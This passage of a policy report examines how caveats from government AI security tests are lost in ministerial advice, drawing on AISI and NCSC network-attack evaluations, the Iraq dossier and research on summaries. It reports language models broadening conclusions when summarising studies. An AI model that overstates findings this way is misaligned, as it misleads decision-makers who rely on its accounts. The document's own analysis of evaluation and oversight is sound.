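| Exposure in Britain | Not measured | "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of company networks |
| Spread | Open-weight models are about four to six months behind | Similar capability will probably reach open models during 2027 |

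In April, ministers had warned businesses about Mythos without mentioning that the test network was undefended. The NCSC did better, keeping the main limits of the test results and adding an estimate of how exposed British networks are, which AISI had not measured. It also identified the organisations most at risk as those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

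Two of the NCSC's judgements are still vague. The NCSC said in a 2024 assessment that it uses an official scale, which ties words to ranges of probability, whenever it makes an assessment or prediction. The scale gives a range for "likely" but not for "possible", and "a proportion" of networks could mean 2% or 40%. "A proportion" appeared in a blog post, where the NCSC may allow itself looser language, but a range would have helped a company decide how much to spend.

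"During 2027" may also suggest too late a date, because a reader could easily take it to mean December. The newest of the three models came out in November 2026, and four to six months later would be March to May 2027. But the AI Security Institute had warned that its earlier estimate of the gap did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability, so a wide range is defensible.

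The caveat most relevant to the advice is that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to the inside of the network than AISI had intended, though no login details. If the models began with this extra access, the test is weaker evidence about how easily they could break in from outside. That matters because the NCSC's top priority for organisations is to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". The fault didn't make the task easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, but it may have reduced the steps the other two models needed.

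The advice is reasonable anyway, because criminals without AI also exploit neglected systems on the internet. The NCSC acknowledged that none of the advice was new. But patching within hours could require staff on call every night, which costs much more than a basic security certificate. An organisation considering that expense has good reason to ask AISI or the NCSC how much the misconfiguration mattered.

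### The American request to test first

AISI can advise the NCSC on a new American model only if it has access to that model. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and said a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

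The stated purpose of the White House's request was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. This is reasonable if a model can find flaws in government software, though it delays the same protection for British systems. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three more models that the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

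The effect on British advice depends on how long the American tests take. Suppose a developer makes a model available 30 days before release and American agencies use 20 of those days. AISI would have ten days, probably too few for its most thorough kind of testing, so its scores would be more likely to be too low. If the Americans used all 30 days, AISI could not start until the model was released, and a warning to ministers would arrive too late for anyone to fix a safeguard first.

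AISI could also rely on American results, but it would then be working from somebody else's report, as a policy official does. If the NSA shared only a conclusion, AISI could not tell a minister how many attempts the model had made or whether its safeguards were on. If AISI waited for the public release, it would still need the developer's help to test the model without its safeguards, as it did for Zero Energy.

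The restriction seems to have been short-lived. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters published. AISI's Zero Energy tests suggest that OpenAI was cooperating by November, though they don't show whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Another request could interrupt British testing again, so officials should tell ministers whether AISI tested a model itself, and when.

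### The December cryptography findings

In early December 2026, the NCSC had to explain a discovery that the United States had told it about in secret. The discovery came from AI companies rather than a government test, but the NCSC faced the same problem of turning a technical finding into short advice.

Two separate pieces of news in the same week made this harder. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the kind of mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. This newer encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break some older methods. The NCSC said the research did not threaten post-quantum encryption and that organisations should keep to existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

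On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's research and "not in the same ballpark". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, gives the fullest account of what Whitehouse would and would not discuss.

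| Confirmed by the NCSC | Withheld by the NCSC |
|---|---|
| The discovery is new and valid | How the NCSC knows that it is valid |
| It affects algorithms now in use | Which algorithms |
| There is no immediate threat | Whether an attack would need a quantum computer |
| The NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels | Who made the discovery, and why the details are secret |

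Whitehouse's statement was useful to the general public. He said that people should not worry about their bank accounts and he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He also estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The statement was much less useful to an organisation whose records must stay secret for 20 years. The NSA had warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, so secrecy could be seriously compromised in the 2030s even if there is "no immediate threat".

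The wording also changed between agencies. The three American agencies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which, taken literally, allows for an immediate threat to a few systems. Whitehouse's "no immediate threat" rules this out. The NCSC may have had evidence for the stronger claim, or Whitehouse may have been shortening the American sentence, and nobody without clearance can tell which.

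The NSA used more alarming language elsewhere. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the agency in its headline. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. These statements are consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a minister who read only one of them would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

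Advice about timing differed too. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. The NCSC headed its notice with a call for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that those deadlines "aren't optional". Without the details of the discovery, a British company can't judge whether 2030 is still soon enough.

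### How secrecy affects caveats

People need to see how testers reached a result to judge its limits. In the encryption case, Anthropic showed the research it published to outside cryptographers before releasing it. Once it was out, other experts quickly pointed out that useful quantum computers were still years away and that RSA, a widely used older method, was unaffected. Nobody outside the cleared group could supply similar caveats for the secret discovery.

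Classification can also remove a caveat even when the receiving agency understood it. Suppose that the invented Model X could break into a network only by exploiting a flaw in one brand of software. A classified report could name the brand, but an unclassified warning might have to refer to "some business networks". Hospitals that use the software wouldn't know to act quickly, and others might pay for protection they don't need.

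Confidentiality agreements with developers create a similar problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave government testers internal documents, models without safeguards, and live scores from the systems that detect misuse. Testers with that help can find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would miss. If an agreement stops them from describing their access, a reader may overestimate how easily a criminal could do the same. Readers had even less information in 2024, when AISI withheld its biology results altogether.

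Developers may not see the findings either. Under the June order, the government shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that companies might learn little about how the government had evaluated their models and would have limited means to challenge a "covered" label. Withholding assessments from developers also removes a check on mistakes. OpenAI, for example, saw the institutes' findings on o1 before the model's release and could have told them if a fault in the test version had distorted a score.

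There are good reasons to withhold some details. During tests by Irregular, a private evaluator, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* omits the technical details because some of the flaws might still exist in products that people use. Confidentiality also encourages developers to share more. Anthropic reported that deeper access had helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and a company that expected its safeguard designs to be published would probably give testers less access.

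These arguments apply much more strongly to the method of an attack than to the limits of a test. AISI could disclose that Zero Energy had no active defenders and that a misconfiguration had helped the models, and this would not tell anyone how to repeat the attack. It could usually give the number of attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards just as safely.

The method and its limits are harder to separate in the encryption discovery. If the NCSC revealed whether an attack needs a quantum computer, organisations could plan better, but hostile mathematicians would also have a better idea of where to look. Withholding that detail while the most sensitive networks change their encryption is defensible. The case for secrecy will weaken as those networks finish, but the agencies have not given a date for publishing more.

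## How caveats are lost in summaries and what helps to keep them

The institutes' published technical reports included most of the caveats that are missing from the 2024 public summaries, so secrecy can't explain those omissions. Research on intelligence, medicine, economics and climate science shows how officials can drop caveats without meaning to mislead anyone.

The evidence from AI testing is mainly documents, such as the paired 2024 reports, that show what caveats were lost. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how ministers read AI test results, so the explanations for these losses and most of the remedies come from other fields, where the readers studied were usually members of the public.

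### How uncertainty disappears

James March and Herbert Simon described the basic process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes it on without the evidence. The next person can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender.

March and Simon did not regard this as a fault. No large organisation could work if its leaders had to read everything, but the process gives a lot of influence to whoever draws the conclusion. An evaluator who writes that a model "can attack weakly defended networks" decides for everyone further up what a set of transcripts means.

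Small losses add up as a finding moves through an organisation. Suppose that five people in turn rewrite a finding, and that each has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat. The chance that it reaches the minister is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If each person had a 95% chance of keeping the caveat, it would have a 77% chance of reaching the final reader. Nobody in the first chain needs to be especially careless for the caveat to disappear most of the time.

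Experiments by the economist Graeber and his co-authors suggest that caveats are lost more easily than findings when people pass information on. People listened to recorded forecasts that included information about their reliability, then recorded their own retellings. Other people heard either the originals or the retellings, and earned money for reporting accurate beliefs. The retellings left out much more of the information about reliability than of the forecasts themselves. After one retelling, reliable and unreliable forecasts had about the same influence on listeners.

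The speakers left out reliability because it was less likely to come to mind, not because they thought it unimportant or hard to explain, and a targeted reminder helped. They spoke from memory, so the result applies most directly to oral briefings. An official writing a submission can look at the technical report again, but only if something prompts them to. A heading for uncertainty, which DWP's template lacked, would be a simple reminder.

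### The Iraq dossier

The best-documented case in British government is the dossier on Iraq's weapons that the government published in September 2002. It drew on papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq the following March. In July 2004 a committee under Lord Butler concluded that before the invasion Iraq had no significant stocks of usable chemical or biological weapons, and perhaps none at all.

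The Butler Review compared the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons with the intelligence assessments behind it. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee had called its intelligence "sporadic and patchy". In August it had written that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons work since late 1998, and on 9 September that intelligence "remains limited". The dossier said that intelligence could not reveal everything but that it gave "a fuller picture". Tony Blair, then prime minister, described that picture to Parliament as "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

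Butler's committee found that the judgements in the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. In its view, the serious weakness was that the dossier did not clearly state the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about thin evidence, so readers could think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

Some caveats had been lost before anyone started on the dossier. The JIC had put its warnings in the body of its papers but left them out of the "Key Judgements", the summary at the front. Experienced readers would have found them, but a hurried reader might not, just as someone who read only the executive summary of AISI's first trends report could miss the words "upper bound".

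The purpose of the text had changed too. The JIC wrote its 9 September paper partly for military planners, who have good reason to prepare for the worst. Its judgements then went into the dossier in shortened form, without some of that context. AI institutes run a similar risk when they test a model without safeguards, because someone may later quote the score as a description of the product on sale.

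Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service in 2002, did not accept the criticism. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, he said that the dossier reflected what officials believed at the time and that such criticism was easy to write afterwards. He had a point, since the caveats would not have corrected a mistaken belief, but readers would have known from them how easily it could be mistaken.

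The UK government accepted Butler's conclusions on the day he reported, according to its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He had recommended stating significant limits next to the Key Judgements. Sir John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC in 2002, told the Iraq Inquiry that the front page of every assessment since then had contained a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. No public evidence shows how much the box has changed ministers' decisions, but it puts the warning where they are most likely to read it.

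The Iraq Inquiry also wanted a clear separation between the people who assess evidence and those who argue for a policy. It criticised the dossier for using the word "programme" loosely, both for a real project to extend a missile's range and for nuclear work that was not a programme "in any meaningful sense". The term "cyber capability" can be just as loose, since it might mean solving a competition puzzle or taking over a network.

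### Exaggeration in press releases

Officials often blame journalists when a finding loses its caveats. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested that explanation on health research in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories, then looked for claims in the releases and news stories that went further than the articles.

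| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented more strongly as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases. The study can't prove that the releases led journalists to exaggerate, because a tempting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. But the differences are large, and reporters with little time often rely on press releases. NIST's DeepSeek release, with its quotation about American dominance, and MeriTalk's headline fit the same pattern.

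Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that careful press releases get less coverage, as press officers may fear. Newspapers covered 57% of the releases that made exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They covered 69% of the releases with a caveat about cause and 51% of those without one, though caveats were so rare that this comparison is weak. These data give an institute no reason to think that a caveat will reduce its coverage.

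### Summaries by language models

Language models can now write the summary instead. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten of them in 2024 and early 2025 on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They compared 4,900 summaries with the originals, looking for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A statement about particular people or a stated quantity becomes a general one.
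- The past tense becomes the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

All three changes occurred in the invented submission about Model X, although a submission does need a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broadly they stated conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the models with summaries of the same medical articles that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

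Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that prompt. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the odds by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest making models report results in the past tense, a change an official could also make by hand.

These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The human experts also set a high standard for comparison, because they were doctors writing for doctors. University press offices exaggerated about a third of the time in Sumner's data, so a model that replaced a press officer might do no more harm than the officer did.

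Other research is more favourable to models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them. Both sets of results could be right, because a check for invented facts could pass a summary that leaves out a caveat such as "on an undefended network". *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier work on medical evidence in which models sometimes overstated results and sometimes made them vaguer.

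Hedging has also become rarer in AI research. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by almost 23% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with models deleting hedges from researchers' drafts, but the timing alone can't rule out a change in researchers' habits.

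British officials have access to AI tools that can write summaries. In January 2025 the government presented Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants, as a way to summarise policy and prepare briefings. It had also tested Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys services for federal agencies, arranged for them to use ChatGPT and Claude for a nominal fee. None of this shows that AISI or CAISI uses a model to turn test results into advice. The closest public evidence is that AISI allows job applicants to use AI in a sample ministerial briefing.

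### Stating probability and confidence separately

Intelligence agencies have tried to preserve uncertainty in their reports by defining the words used to express it. British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. American agencies follow ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The table combines the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

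| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
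| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The two scales mostly agree, but a 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale and "unlikely" on the US scale. If AISI and CAISI wrote a joint assessment using these terms, they would have to give the percentages or choose one scale.

Neither scale includes "could" or "might". The UK government warns analysts against words that imply a judgement without making it clear. AISI's directors used a word that the yardstick was meant to replace when they wrote that AI "could" outpace human oversight.

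Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, while confidence is how solid the basis for that estimate is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and another hundred tosses would hardly change that estimate. An official might also give a new model a 50% chance of defeating a well-defended network because nobody has tried it, but a single good test could move that estimate to 10% or 90%. Although the probabilities are the same, only the second gives a minister a reason to pay for more testing before an expensive decision.

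British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They should also explain what causes the remaining doubt and, where possible, how to reduce it. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A busy reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that the risk is high.

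In AI tests, the standard error mainly affects how precisely evaluators can state a success rate. A weak test set-up, an old version of the model or a lack of defenders affects how much anyone should rely on that rate outside the test. Padilla, Powell and colleagues make a similar distinction in forecasting, between uncertainty that can be expressed as a numerical range and doubts about how well the numbers represent reality.

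A confidence rating helps only if people agree on what it means. Analysts in the United States have struggled to agree because ICD 203 never defined the levels, according to the National Intelligence University. An institute that adopted such ratings would need to publish its criteria, which could, for instance, rule out "high" for any claim about real networks that depends on one simulation.

### How readers take the words

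Readers can misread probability terms even when a fixed scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses such a scale. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its writers had in mind. The participants' estimates were too close to 50%. They took "very likely", which meant more than 90%, as considerably less than that, and "very unlikely" as more likely than intended. Many still misread the terms when they had the official table of meanings.

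The answers improved when the researchers printed the numbers next to the words in the sentence. Budescu's team found the same pattern in a larger study, published in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries. The participants were mostly ordinary readers, and their views on climate change affected their answers, so ministers might do better. Still, writing "highly likely (80–90%)" is safer and takes very little effort.

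The error could change a decision. Suppose disconnecting some hospital systems is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 75%. A minister who reads "highly likely" as 65% would leave the systems connected, even though the analyst meant at least 80%.

Agencies have long resisted using numbers to express uncertainty. The CIA has published a history of one attempt, which began in January 1976 when the Defense Intelligence Agency started putting percentages in two of its main products. Nearly four decades later, American officials were still looking for better ways to express uncertainty.

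One reason people are reluctant to admit doubt is that they fear losing trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact or figure either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. An institute should therefore prefer "between 12% and 74%" to "this figure is subject to some uncertainty".

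That result applies best to margins of error. Many caveats about AI tests concern the quality of the evidence, and these seem to reduce trust more. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, a study of public health information, people trusted a claim less and relied on it less when they learned that the evidence behind it was weak. Ministers ought to rely less on weak evidence, so this effect is not a good reason for an institute to leave the caveat out, even if it wants attention.

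### Rules for drafting

Britain already has general guidance on analysis for government. The Treasury published the Aqua Book in 2015, after errors in the Department for Transport's modelling forced the government to cancel a competition to run the West Coast rail line. The Aqua Book says good analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, with its uncertainty managed. It also says different people should commission, carry out and check the analysis.

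For an AI test, the commissioner might be the official who will write the submission. That official should tell the testers beforehand which decision the minister faces, so that they can say which of the test's limits matter to that decision. The guidance was written after an expensive failure and hasn't been tested experimentally, but following this part of it requires only a conversation.

Another useful rule is to return the final text to the person who ran the test, because lawyers, press officers and private secretaries may change a draft after a researcher has approved it. The Butler Review provides some evidence for this rule. In September 2002, new intelligence that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents influenced the drafting of the dossier. Key experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff never saw it, for reasons of secrecy, so they could not comment on its credibility.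 The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that intelligence the next year.

Authors who approve a summary won't catch every missing caveat. Academics had helped to produce the exaggerated press releases in Sumner's study, and researchers can want attention as much as anyone else. Asking the author "Is any sentence here broader than your result?" may work better than a general request for comments. A tester could answer that question about a 100-word paragraph in a few minutes, even the day before a model's release.

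Officials can make the check easier by linking each claim to its source. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require intelligence assessments to be fully referenced, so that readers can trace each judgement to its evidence. If the ministers' April 2026 letter had given a reference for "doubling every four months", someone might have noticed the mistake about what was doubling.

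Reporting standards could protect caveats at an earlier stage. STREAM, a standard published in 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, sets out what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models, including how they equipped the model and how they interpreted the results. The standard was developed for AI testing, but it covers long reports, where caveats are already fairly safe.

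Since 2008, medical researchers have had a checklist, CONSORT for Abstracts, for the short summary at the top of a clinical trial report. Sally Hopewell and colleagues found in 2012 that abstracts improved in journals whose editors actively enforced it. A similar checklist for AI test summaries might require the number of attempts, the token budget, the model version, the state of the safeguards and whether defenders were present. Someone would need the authority to send back summaries that left these out.

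Even a short checklist can fill a page, so the drafter needs a way to choose which caveats to put in the main text. The most practical test is whether the minister would do anything differently if the caveat turned out to matter. If so, it belongs next to the recommendation, along with the decision it would change; otherwise it can go in an annex. Under a similar ODNI rule, analysts should explain what follows if an important assumption proves wrong and identify what would change their judgement.

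### One sentence rewritten

In April 2026 AISI's main finding about Claude Mythos Preview could have fitted into one sentence: the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose that a minister had to decide whether to warn industry and whether to pay for new defences for the country's most critical networks. A hurried official might write:

> Claude Mythos Preview can take over corporate networks.

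An official who followed the rules above might write this instead:

> In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had given it access, and nobody was defending the network. With repeated attempts, the model is highly likely (80–90%) to take over the network of a small, poorly defended firm that an attacker has already entered. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on one simulated network. AISI has not tested a well-defended network. If the model could defeat one, critical networks would need new defences too, so we recommend testing whether it can before you decide on the spending.

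This version has just over 90 words, so it would fit within the 100 that DWP allowed for describing an issue. It reports the result in the past tense and keeps the two conditions that matter most. The probability and the confidence rating are in separate sentences, and the last sentence connects the missing test to a decision. The summary leaves out the token budget because it would not change either choice.

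AISI published no such probability, so "highly likely" is only an illustration. Ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, but ten attempts are too few to establish that the rate is 30%. The 95% confidence interval goes as low as 7%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in ten would be only about half. Real firms also differ from the simulation. For both reasons, a tester might reasonably choose "likely" instead, and would have to explain why, which is much of the benefit of using the scale.

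### Will ministers ignore hedged advice?

Some officials think caveats make advice useless. Witnesses told Butler's committee that ministers got no help from papers with "on the one hand" and "on the other" but no conclusion. For that reason the JIC gave its single best judgement, usually without stating how confident it was.

A vague caveat such as "further research is needed" gives a minister nothing to act on. Adding every number from the technical report would not help much either. In *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, Broniatowski (2019) draws on research into how people understand risk and argues that decision-makers need the gist, meaning what the facts amount to in context. If analysts supply only precise details, such as "3 of 10 attempts", a reader may draw the wrong conclusion.

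A clear recommendation can include a caveat, though. The rewritten paragraph gives the minister one conclusion about poorly defended firms and one specific thing to find out before spending money on critical networks. The best evidence that readers tolerate such caveats comes from journalists and the public, who may differ from ministers. But leaving caveats out can also do harm. The Iraq Inquiry found that the belief that the dossier had overstated its evidence damaged trust in later government statements, especially those based on intelligence that outsiders can't check. Much of AISI's advice also relies on evidence that outsiders can't check.

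### Probabilities without a base rate

A more technical objection is that probability words can give a false impression of precision. Forecasters can say that rain is 70% likely because they have records of many similar days, but there are no such records of how often criminals use a new AI model to shut down a British hospital. An official who calls such an attack "unlikely" is in effect giving it a 25% to 35% chance without that data.

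The objection applies much more strongly to statements about harm, which a capability test does not measure, than to the test result itself. If a model completed an attack in all 12 runs, the evaluators have measured a success rate, at least for that network.

The UK government expresses probability in words partly because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and an exact figure would look too precise. This only partly helps, since each word stands for a range of numbers. A better answer, from *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, is for experts to say how strong their evidence is. Otherwise decision-makers have to guess, and they may guess wrong. A minister who hears only that an attack "could" happen will still act as if it had some probability.

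If the evidence can't support one of the yardstick's narrow ranges, the official can give a wider one. Suppose AISI thought the chance of a serious attack was somewhere between 5% and 40%. That range would justify a warning that is worth issuing at any chance above 2%, but it would not settle whether to take a step that makes sense only above 20%, and the official should tell the minister so. Sometimes no range is defensible, and Butler thought the JIC had been right to withhold a judgement when the evidence was insubstantial.

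Institutes can also check whether their probabilities are accurate. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. The analysts' probabilities matched events well and were, if anything, too cautious, although many questions had no obvious base rate. AISI could keep the same kind of record. If it called 20 events "highly likely", about 16 to 18 should happen.
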